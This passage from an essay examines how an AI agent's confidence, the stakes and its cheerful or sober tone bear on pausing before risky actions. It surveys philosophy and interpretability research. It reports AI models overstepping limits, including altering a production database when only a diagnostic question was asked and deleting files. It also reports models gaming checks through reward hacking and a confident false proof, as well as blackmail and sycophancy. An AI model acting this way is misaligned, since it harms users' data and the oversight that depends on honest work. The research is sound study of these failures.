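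Douglas lets the stakes help decide which errors to guard against, but doesn't count them as evidence. A possible $50,000 loss is a good reason to read another log or mention the nightly login, but not to think the database is live. She and Jeffrey are closer on this point than the dispute suggests, and an agent can satisfy both by giving its estimate along with the observations that could overturn it.

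Some of Rudner's problem returns when an agent reports a probability in words instead of a number. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering how they have to report their results. An agent that reports 97% as "confident" has treated the remaining 3% as too small to mention, which is reasonable when $20 is at stake but not when $50,000 is.

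Evidence that the stakes are high can sometimes also justify lower confidence. Suppose the agent is 97% confident that the database is a disposable copy, then opens it and finds thousands of real customer addresses. If 5% of disposable copies and 80% of live databases contain such data, the probability that this one is disposable falls to about 67%. The addresses show that a mistake would do serious harm, but the estimate falls because such data is more common in live databases.

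### Whether the agent still knows

Some philosophers go further and argue that the stakes affect what a person knows. Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, describe a traveller in Boston who hears from a stranger that a train makes all the small stops. If the traveller would only mildly prefer an express, the stranger's word seems enough for them to know that it does. If their career depends on reaching one of those stops in time, the same evidence doesn't seem enough, and they should check.

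Fantl and McGrath admit that intuitions about trains won't convince an opponent, so they argue from the principle that if someone knows something, it should be fine for them to act on it. An agent that knew the database was disposable could delete it without asking. With $50,000 at risk, it shouldn't do that, so by this principle it doesn't know the database is disposable. Stanley, in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*, also holds that knowledge depends partly on what is at stake for the person. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment.

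This view doesn't support lowering the 97%. Fantl and McGrath say that having a lot at stake doesn't change the probability of a claim, except in rare cases where someone has special background information. But when the stakes are high, the agent is no longer entitled to say flatly, "This is the disposable copy."

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, propose a stricter rule, under which people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. In one of their examples, a doctor uses a needle without knowing that it is safe. The doctor is negligent even if the needle turns out to be fine, and having been very confident is no excuse. In another, a master chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done, and the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is. "Clean up the old test data" is a similar instruction, because it covers the database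 only if the database holds test data. By this standard, "I'm confident this is safe" does not justify deleting it.

This would be too strict as a complete rule for agents, since the agent with $20 at risk is right to delete at 97%. Hawthorne and Stanley can allow that, because they separate the choice from the reason for it. In another example, a surgeon rightly performs an operation that is worth its risk but wrongly reasons that the patient will not die. Likewise, the agent's reason for deleting should be that the database is probably disposable and a mistake would cost little.

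How an agent records its confidence matters because it rereads its own notes. If it writes "this is the disposable copy" before a $20 step, it may rely on that sentence six steps later, when $50,000 is at risk. If it also writes that it is 97% sure, it can check whether that is sure enough for the later step.

Weatherson (2024), who defends a version of pragmatic encroachment in *Interests*, says that most philosophers who write about such cases seem to reject it. On the majority view, the traveller still knows but would be irrational to rely on that knowledge. Fantl and McGrath quote one explanation from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, that people should be cautious about giving their word when a great deal depends on it, even if they know. *Pragmatics without Pragmatism* likewise argues that some high-stakes statements sound odd because of how people use language in conversation, not because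 knowledge depends on stakes. Much of the case for encroachment rests on a link between knowledge and reasoning about what to do, which Brown (2008) criticises in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*.

Weatherson replies that the majority view leads sensible people to say strange things. An agent that follows it might write, "This is the disposable copy, but it might not be, so I'm asking." That sounds close to a contradiction, while "This is probably the disposable copy, but I'm asking because a mistake would be serious" sounds fine. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* explains the difference without making probability depend on the stakes. On its account, a person believes something outright only if they are sure enough to act on it, and how sure they must be depends on the situation. Higher stakes can therefore rule out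 the flat statement even though the probability is still 97%.

Unlike the other versions, the one that opens Weatherson's *Knowledge* (2024) ties the loss of knowledge to long odds instead of high stakes, which suits agents. Weatherson says there that knowledge often goes away when checking first is trivial. The asking formula has the same feature, because c and L appear in it only as a ratio. A question that costs $1 before a possible $50,000 loss sets the same threshold as a check that costs a twenty-fifth of a cent before a possible $20 loss, if both catch the same share of errors. Agents can often make checks that cheap, such as a query that lists the latest logins, so skipping one is a mistake even when little is at risk.

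None of these philosophers gives the agent a reason to adjust its estimate because the stakes are higher. They disagree about what "I'm confident this is safe" asserts. Some views imply that an agent that says it with $50,000 at risk is claiming knowledge it lacks, and others that it is making a careless promise about something it knows. On both kinds of view, the agent should check first.

### Tone as a signal

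An agent's tone asserts nothing, so the arguments about estimates and assertions don't settle what it should be. But tone can still be informative if it varies with risk. If an agent writes "Great, on it!" before every action, whether a harmless deletion or a dangerous one, a reader who knows this habit learns nothing about the risk from the message. The same is true if the agent is always solemn.

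Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are risky. It sounds upbeat before 95% of the safe actions and 20% of the risky ones.

| | Safe actions | Risky actions | Share that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat message | 931 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Sober message | 49 | 16 | 25% |

An action with a sober message has about a 25% chance of being risky, compared with 2% for all actions. A user who examined only the actions with sober messages would look at 65 of the 1,000 and see 16 of the 20 risky ones. Three out of four checks would be unnecessary, but the user would have 935 fewer actions to examine.

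The signal depends on the agent detecting the risk. If it is sober before only 40% of risky actions, an action with a sober message has a 14% chance of being risky, and the other 12 risky actions go ahead with a cheerful message. The agent that followed links out of a disposable folder and deleted 48,000 working files would probably have sounded cheerful, because it hadn't identified what it was about to delete. A user who had learned to relax at a cheerful message would then be worse off than one who ignored tone.

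Incentives could also make an agent's tone uninformative. An agent that benefits from quick approval has a reason to sound upbeat even before risky actions. If it sounded upbeat before 95% of risky actions, as it does before other actions, then an action that followed a sober message would have a 2% chance of being risky, the same as any other action.

Tone is also a crude signal, because a single range from cheerful to grave has to convey both how unsure the agent is and how much is at stake. A sober message might mean that the agent is as likely to be wrong as right about a scratch file, in which case the user would want to check the file's contents. It might also mean that the agent is nearly certain about a customer database, and then the user would want to find the latest backup. Experiments would be needed to show whether people draw any of these conclusions from an agent's tone.

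One objection to matching the agent's manner to the stakes is that it would misreport the agent's estimate, and this is right about numbers. Suppose the agent lowers its stated confidence that a deletion is safe from 97% to 60% because $50,000 is at risk. The user also factors in the $50,000, so the stakes are counted twice. The user calculates an expected loss of $20,000 instead of $1,500, and might pay $5,000 for an audit that isn't worth it. Over time the user would notice that 97% of these "60%" deletions were fine and start to ignore the figure, leaving the agent no way to report a real 60%.

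The objection is weaker against a change of tone, as long as the message states the same probability. Some readers will still take a serious tone as doubt. The agent can prevent this by stating both its confidence and the consequence of being wrong: "I'm 97% sure this is the disposable copy. If I'm wrong, we lose the customer records."

The other objection is that staged worry is insincere. An agent that says "I'm really nervous about this one" only because a rule classed the action as risky has no basis for claiming that feeling. But the same objection applies to "I'm so excited to tidy this up!", so it is no reason to prefer constant cheerfulness. An agent can drop the exclamation marks without pretending to be afraid, just as a pharmacist can stop chatting to explain a dangerous dose. "I can't undo this, and I haven't checked last night's logins" is sober, and its truth depends only on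 the database and what the agent has done.

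## How positive emotion representations affect pausing before an action

An agent can compare its confidence with a threshold only if it stops before it acts. Whether a model stops seems to depend partly on internal activity that corresponds to emotions. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic researchers, who made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally more "peaceful" or "relaxed" and found that it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. This finding offers limited support for the worry that cheerful agents are careless, because being calm differs from being cheerful, and a model's internal state can differ from its tone.

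### How researchers find and use an emotion vector

As a language model reads, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. An emotion vector is a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers that accompanies text about one emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 171 of these vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a study published in April 2026. Hollowell (2026) explains their method step by step in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* and repeats it on one of Google's open models.

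The method starts with 171 emotion words and 100 story topics. Claude writes 12 short stories for each pairing, 205,200 in all, and each story shows a character feeling the emotion without naming it. The model under study then reads the stories while the researchers record its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They average the activity over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for that emotion. Finally they subtract the average for all 171 emotions:

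v(relaxed) = average over "relaxed" stories − average over all stories.

If one of the numbers averages 5 in the relaxed stories and 3 overall, the corresponding number in the relaxed vector is 2. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the effect of topic mostly cancels out. To remove other patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers run the model on neutral dialogues and find the main directions in which its activity varies. They take enough of these directions to account for half the variation and subtract from each emotion vector the part that lies along them.

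Researchers can use the result to read a model or to steer it. To read it, they measure how strongly the activity at a given token points along the vector. To steer it, they add a multiple of the vector while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's activity, v is the vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the emotion. The prompt stays the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the change made inside the model.

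The 171 emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 differed most along an axis that correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is (correlation 0.81). The next axis correlated with arousal, or how activated or intense an emotion is (correlation 0.66). "Relaxed" and "excited" are both pleasant, so they differ mainly in arousal.

Arousal has been harder to reproduce than valence. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 for valence. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) also reports valence correlations of up to 0.83 in two smaller models. The arousal correlations reached 0.45 with stories written by one model, but only about 0.2 with stories written by the other. A researcher comparing a calm agent with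 an eager one is therefore relying on arousal, the less dependable axis.

Unlike these two replications, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested steering. In all nine models tested, steering towards emotions such as calm, happy or desperate moved the model in the intended direction. This shows that the vectors can steer models other than Claude, but not how they affect an agent's decisions.

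### Internal states that did not show in the text

Steering Sonnet 4.5 also changed what it did. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how pushing the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail a person who stood in the way of its goal, and more likely to reward-hack, which means passing a task's checks without doing the task properly. Pushing it towards "loving" made it more sycophantic.

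In the reward-hacking experiment, the model's tone did not reliably reflect its internal state. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, with no visible sign of desperation in its writing. Steering it away from "calm" also increased cheating, but the text became agitated, with capitalised interjections and sentences that broke off. A user watching for an agitated tone would have noticed a problem only in the second case.

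Peiris also describes an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something that couldn't be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active during its genuine attempts, dropped when it settled on a trivial shortcut, and rose briefly when it doubted that the shortcut would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. Its confident tone did match its internal state in this case, but neither was a sign that the proof was correct.

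Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Williams reports that in Sonnet 4.5 it increased the activity of representations of introspective emotions, such as brooding, reflective and vulnerable, and reduced the activity of expressive ones, such as playful, exuberant and spiteful. So if post-training gave the assistant an upbeat manner, it didn't do so by making the model more exuberant internally.

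The shifts were nearly the same in neutral scenarios as in challenging ones, including those that were dangerous or high-stakes (correlation 0.90). The researchers took this to mean that post-training changes the model's emotions in one general way, rather than specifically for difficult situations. Hollowell points out that they measured the model before post-training with vectors taken from the finished model, so they assumed that the directions themselves hadn't moved.

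Sonnet 4.5's internal state does respond to danger, though. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's activity moved along the valence axis. A developer who wanted an agent's tone to follow the stakes could therefore start from this signal, at least for dangers that are apparent from the text.

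### The experiment on destructive actions

The system card for Mythos Preview describes a test of whether these internal states affect destructive actions. As in its earlier comparison of models, Anthropic had a model continue real Claude Code transcripts from just before a destructive action. In some of these transcripts, the agent had changed a production database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

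This experiment used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which the problem was more pronounced. The researchers recorded how often the continuations contained deliberation (a block of written reasoning) and how often they contained a destructive tool call. Deliberation generally made a destructive action less likely, seemingly because it made the risks more salient to the model.

They then repeated this while steering with a large set of emotion vectors, persona vectors, and vectors from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers obtain persona vectors by comparing a model's activity when it is prompted to adopt different personalities. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into thousands of narrower features. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

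| Steering towards | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigorous personas | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The positive and negative vectors moved the rates in opposite directions, so the general damage that steering can do to a model's performance wouldn't explain these results.

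Anthropic's chart compares the rate when a vector is added with the rate when it is subtracted, and a gap between the two can arise in different ways. Suppose the unsteered agent acts destructively 40% of the time and the gap is ten points. Adding calm may have raised the rate to 50% while subtracting it did nothing, which would mean that calm does harm. Or adding calm may have done nothing while subtracting it lowered the rate to 30%, which would mean that a little tension makes the agent less destructive than it ordinarily is. Anthropic describes the effect as an increase in destructive behaviour under positive steering.

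The experiment also doesn't show whether calm causes harm by suppressing deliberation. Both measures changed together, which fits that explanation, but calm could also make the model less cautious directly. Researchers could test this by requiring a block of reasoning in every continuation and steering again. If the calm and paranoid versions then behaved alike, making agents reason before risky actions would be enough to cancel the effect. If the calm version still did more damage, its reasoning would presumably be less careful too.

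### The same pattern without steering

Steering might push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so the researchers also looked at unsteered transcripts. They compared the model's activity in the steps before a destructive tool call with that before a harmless continuation in an otherwise similar transcript. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive calls, and negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active. This matches the steering results and suggests that these states also occur without steering.

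However, in all the harmless continuations in this comparison, the model stopped to reason. We therefore can't tell whether positive emotion precedes destructive actions in particular or any action taken without deliberation. An agent that renames a file without deliberating might show the same positive activity while simply working efficiently. Comparing destructive calls with harmless ones that the model also made without deliberating would distinguish the two possibilities.

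Anthropic called the emotion results somewhat unexpected and offered a tentative explanation based on human psychology. People in a negative mood tend to ruminate and feel less in control. By analogy, negative emotion vectors and rigorous personas may push a model to stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks, while positive emotion vectors may push it to act immediately.

Another Anthropic finding suggests that negative emotions may also work by making wrongdoing more noticeable to the model. The researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model had been acting aggressively. At moderate strength, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. The ten emotion vectors closest to this feature were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", though the resemblance was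 slight, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 means the same direction). In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

### What post-training changed

Post-training doesn't seem to have made Mythos Preview carelessly cheerful. When Anthropic gave the same transcripts to versions of the model from before and after post-training, the emotion vectors were mostly about as active in both. The persona vectors linked to rigour were more active after post-training, which would fit with training that teaches a model to deliberate before it acts.

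Behaviour changed less uniformly. In a separate test, the base and post-trained models continued transcripts that Anthropic had flagged for misbehaviour and cut just before it occurred. The post-trained model showed modestly less destructive action and concealment, while overeagerness and cheating on tasks increased the most. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained model wrote the earlier part of each transcript, which may already have contained subtle misbehaviour for the base model to continue.

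The overeagerness probably didn't come from a general rise in positive emotion, since the emotion vectors had hardly changed. Anthropic had more success tracing bad behaviour to specific training examples, which it found by searching the data for key phrases and commands. These examples had reinforced closely related actions. If such examples are the usual cause, developers would do better to fix the training tasks than to make the persona more sober.

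Anthropic also found that the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, so results from an early version of Mythos Preview may not apply unchanged to the final version, let alone to other companies' models.

### Mixed results from open models

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered emotions in a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They varied valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. They also built a simple agent with a planner, a decider that checks the plans and picks the answers, and an executor that carries out the steps.

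Several of their results agree with Anthropic's. The agent revised its plans least often at a valence of +6, 23% less than in a neutral state. At −3, a mildly negative state, it produced the most workable plans and had its highest overall success rate, 16% above neutral. That state also cut the risk of an unsafe response to prompts designed to elicit harmful output by 53%.

Other results favour positive states. On logic, coding and maths problems, accuracy peaked at a positive valence and was on average 3.4% higher than in the neutral state, though the best setting moved closer to neutral as problems got harder. Positive states also made the model more likely to finish with a usable answer. At +3, the agent's decider more often picked the answer in which the executor had expressed the most confidence, which is an improvement only if that confidence is a good guide to which answer is right.

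The agent's overall success was highest when its arousal was mildly raised, even though it replanned 46% less than in the neutral state, a larger drop than any from valence. Some of the replanning it skipped may have been needless second-guessing. But these tasks involved finding answers, so the agent lost little by not stopping to reconsider. If it had been deleting files, the harm from one missed check could have outweighed the benefit of many quick successes.

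In chatbot tests, arousal had a clearer effect than valence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1 8B while it responded to harmful requests. Raising arousal lowered its refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%, and reducing arousal by the same amount raised it to 93.5%. On questions about politics, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% with higher arousal and 61% with lower arousal. Steering along random directions made little difference.

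In these tests, a calmer model was more willing to refuse, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding about peaceful and relaxed states. Those states are pleasant as well as calm, and the pleasantness may have outweighed the calm in Mythos Preview. An excited state is both pleasant and aroused, so it could be worse than either alone. Alternatively, refusing a harmful request and pausing in the middle of a legitimate task may depend on different processes.

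Sun, Yan and colleagues think arousal affects refusals partly through individual words. Refusals tend to use words such as "can't" and "sorry", while compliant answers start with words like "Here" and "Yes". The two sets of words lie in different parts of the emotion space, so steering changes which set is more likely. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 of these words at their starting values, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering, but freezing 21 random words had no effect. Something similar could happen in an agent, because whether it starts to reason or issues a tool call also depends on the next few tokens it produces. A "relaxed" vector might make the tool call more likely without changing how the model assesses the danger. This is a conjecture, but it could explain some of the effect on pausing.

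Negative states don't reliably prevent harmful actions either. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction for pain in 25 open models and tested its effects on Qwen 2.5 models by offering them buttons to press. Models steered or fine-tuned towards pain chose buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions hardly changed, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain its choices.

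A fear vector of the same size produced far fewer of these choices. Sadness also led to harmful choices when the other button did nothing. Pain led to them far more often than that, even when the alternative was a harmless deletion. Pain, sadness and fear are all unpleasant but had very different effects, so the frustration and paranoia vectors may have protected Mythos Preview for some reason other than being unpleasant.

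All of these studies changed the models' internal activity directly. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used text instead, which is closer to how a user or developer would set an agent's persona. They had each model imagine a scene that would evoke an emotion and then play the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, and the other two pay $50 per draw and come out ahead.

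In an earlier study of people playing this game, happy players tended to decide by intuition and sad players to deliberate, the same contrast Anthropic proposed for Mythos Preview. On average, emotion had no significant effect on the language models. In some settings anger made them less sensitive to penalties, and early in the game it could make them settle on a few decks too soon. The experiments focused on anger, so the null result is only modest evidence about happiness. It suggests that putting a model into an emotional scene can have much less effect than changing its activity directly.

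### Is valence the cause?

Peiris questions whether the vectors represent emotions. Researchers extract them from stories, where people feel relaxed in certain kinds of situation, so the vectors may instead represent features of the situation, such as how many options are left or whether the consequences are reversible. On this view, steering towards "relaxed" might act more like a false hint that nothing serious can go wrong, rather than giving the agent a mood.

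Peiris points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet the vectors for both made Mythos Preview deliberate more. This is easy to explain if both vectors put the model in a situation that calls for care. The same idea could also explain why desperation goes with cheating while other unpleasant emotions seem to prevent destructive actions, since desperation belongs to situations where the legitimate options have run out. A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that negative emotions differ in their effects on people too. Peiris thinks this reply makes the emotional explanation hard to test, and proposes measuring emotion vectors and the narrower features in the same episodes to see which track the behaviour better.

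If the emotion itself makes the agent careless, a less relaxed agent should be safer. If the vector instead represents a safe situation, a developer would help more by showing the agent that the database is live and has no backup.

Data on Claude models' preferred tasks also suggest that the emotion vectors measure more than valence. Peiris notes that emotional activity on these tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model. The vectors may partly track how engaged the model is. Readings at single tokens are also unreliable. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors in Gemma peaked on tokens with no conceptual meaning of their own, although the surrounding passages were usually emotional. Anyone who monitors an agent for excess cheerfulness should therefore look at whole passages.

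Williams accepts that these internal states affect behaviour but doubts that they are functional valence, which means states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure whether or not the model feels anything. Such states should motivate a system to seek more of some things and less of others, and perhaps give it a common scale for comparing options. They should also belong to the system itself, but Sonnet 4.5 used the same vectors for its own emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters, which is evidence that they don't. Williams suggests that the vectors may be closer to beliefs about how a character feels.

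Williams also points out that Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 towards particular emotions but never along the valence axis itself. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and they concluded that valence alone wasn't enough to drive it. The Mythos Preview results are more consistent, but both positive emotions that Anthropic names are calm ones, so the results don't separate the effect of valence from that of calm.

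People and animals in a good mood more often interpret ambiguous cues as favourable, and Williams lists this effect as untested in models. If models do the same, a relaxed agent that found a database with "test" in its name would be quicker to conclude that the database was disposable. A researcher could test this by giving an agent mixed evidence about a database, steering it, and measuring the probability it assigns to the database being disposable. If that probability rose, the emotion would be distorting the agent's estimate. If only the deletions increased, the emotion would be lowering the confidence the agent requires before acting, and a harness could correct for that by applying its own threshold to the estimate.

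The closest evidence is a study by Han and colleagues, which Williams summarises. They trained a small Qwen model on mazes containing rewarded and penalised squares and extracted the directions associated with each. Steering towards reward made the model report more confidence in its answers to factual questions and comply with more requests. Steering towards the penalty made it refuse more and repeatedly interrupt sound reasoning to look for mistakes. Williams argues that this direction represents how well a task is going, which people can track without feeling any pleasure.

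If agents have a similar direction, they might be most dangerous after a run of successes. The developer who lost 48,000 files had just watched his agent complete ten tasks without trouble. By then the agent's internal sense of progress and its stated confidence could both have been high, even if its persona was dry. Nobody measured that agent's internal activity, so this is only a possibility, but it would give users a reason to ask for a check late in a smooth session.

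### From a relaxed state to a cheerful persona

The argument that a cheerful persona makes an agent reckless assumes that the persona changes the model's internal state, that the new state reduces deliberation or otherwise makes the agent less cautious, and that this leads to more destructive actions. Anthropic's experiment began with the internal state, so it tested only the last two assumptions.

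An instruction to be cheerful may activate an agent's positive emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors were active when Sonnet 4.5 expressed an emotion in its usual voice and when a user asked it to play a character with that emotion. Emotional text also activates these vectors, and an agent rereads its own messages, so a series of cheerful updates might keep them active. However, the desperation case shows that a model's tone can differ from its internal state, and the prompts in the gambling study had no significant effect on average.

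Even if a persona does activate these vectors, the effect could be far smaller than that of steering. Suppose, for illustration, that steering raised the rate of destructive actions from 40% to 50%, while a cheerful prompt raised it only to 41%. An 80% chance of detecting the first difference would require about 400 continuations under each condition, but the same chance of detecting the second would require about 38,000. A small test could therefore miss an effect that would still lead to many more destructive actions across millions of sessions.

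The persona also has to produce the right emotion. "Great, on it!" expresses eagerness, which differs from "peaceful" even though both are positive. The chatbot results suggest that an eager state might make an agent more compliant than a calm one, but the small agent did best with mildly raised arousal. Steering Mythos Preview with vectors such as "excited" and "enthusiastic" would test this much more directly.

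Anthropic also believes that these behaviours are much rarer and less severe in the final version of Mythos Preview than in the early versions it steered. Positive emotion representations might still increase destructive actions in the final version, but from a lower starting rate. Training a model to be warm differs from steering because it changes the model's weights, not just its activity in one session.

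The results for rigorous personas may be more useful to developers than those for emotions. Frustration and paranoia reduced destructive actions, but few people would want to work with a frustrated or paranoid agent. Vectors for "cautious" and "analytical" also reduced destructive actions, and nothing in the experiment suggests that an agent can't be friendly and cautious at once. However, an agent that deliberates at length before renaming a file wastes time. Anthropic's transcripts all came from sessions that had ended in a destructive action, so the experiment couldn't measure how many needless pauses each vector would cause.

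An experiment on personas could reuse the same transcripts. Researchers would change only the instructions, asking for a cheerful, plain, sober or cautious manner, without directly altering the model's internal activity. They would also add transcripts in which the next action was harmless. For every transcript, they would record the emotion vectors, the deliberation and the final action. If the cheerful agent's positive vectors rose and it deliberated less only before destructive actions, the worry about personas would be largely right. If it deliberated less before every action, the persona would make the agent faster but less careful, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on the stakes. If only the agent's tone changed, any danger from cheerfulness would have to come from the tone's effect on the user.

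## What training for a warm or lively persona does to judgement

Developers usually shape an assistant's personality by training it on examples, rewarding the answers people like, or describing in writing the character it should have, rather than by editing its internal activity. The best evidence on how this affects judgement comes from a 2026 study in *Nature*, in which training five models to be warmer made them give more wrong answers, especially to users who were sad or already mistaken. There is less evidence on liveliness. In one study, descriptions of an outgoing, enthusiastic character changed how models described themselves but not how much they risked in a game. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies an agent's warmth or enthusiasm and measures how often it pauses or makes wrong tool calls.

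### How an assistant gets its manner

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. OpenAI starts with a model that only continues text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses from people or existing models, so the model can pick up the manner of those responses as well as their content. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

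Some developers also write down the character they want. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote "constitutions" of eight or more first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a constitution in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) of one copy of a model. They then trained another copy, which never saw the constitution, to write as the first copy would. Each token the trainee writes gets the score

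score = log(probability from the copy with the constitution) − log(probability from the trainee).

If the trainee gives the word "reliable" a 10% chance and the other copy gives it 30%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Training then makes the word more likely. After 500 rounds, a successful trainee behaves as though it had the constitution in front of it.

A company that builds on someone else's model can set the model's manner through the system prompt alone. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex now has an elaborate "Personality" section. OpenCode tells Claude models that they are "the best coding agent on the planet" but gives its default models a plain job description. Hermes adds "Operate like a careful senior engineer" when it detects coding work. In the travel-planning trial in *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), some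 customers got an assistant told to be enthusiastic and act like "a charming hotel concierge".

Users can also set ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm to More, Default or Less. OpenAI illustrates these settings with answers to a request for interview tips. The more enthusiastic answer includes "Let's make you stand out", while the less enthusiastic one includes the point that research generally improves interview preparation. OpenAI describes the less enthusiastic style as calmer and more objective, and tells users that their choice of style doesn't change ChatGPT's capabilities. It adds that the Friendly personality's chatty style won't appear in code the user asks for. OpenAI is presenting style as separate from substance, although it had already found that this isn't always true.

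### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, the latest in a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. By OpenAI's account, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

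The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example, a blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer that skips a problem scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so training would favour flattery even though nobody had meant to reward it.

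OpenAI didn't catch the problem in testing. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which they hadn't been told to look for. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It now says personality problems should be able to block a launch.

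The case shows that a model's tone and advice can get worse at the same time, but not that the tone caused the bad advice. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and rewarding the model for users' approval could have caused both. Testing whether tone alone affects substance requires training on answers that differ only in tone.

### Training five models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. For training data, they took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 responses, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each response to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language, words like "we", and validation of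 the user's feelings. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

Before and after the training, the researchers tested each model on questions with checkable answers about general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to each task's original error rate.

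The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points. Averaged across the models, the gap passed 10 points only when the researchers added something to the question. One set of tests added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. Another added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

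| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A statement of high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. The figure for stakes combines messages with high and low stated stakes, so it could hide a difference between them, but it provides no evidence that mentioning the stakes made the warm models more careful.

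A summary with the same title from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) quotes a warm model that was asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which is a myth. The model replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" That answer sounds enthusiastic as well as warm, so the training may have raised both enthusiasm and warmth. The warmth score wouldn't separate them, because it measures how closely the language resembles talk between friends instead of strangers.

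### What the controls rule out

The warm models could have made more errors for reasons unrelated to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues tested four of them.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
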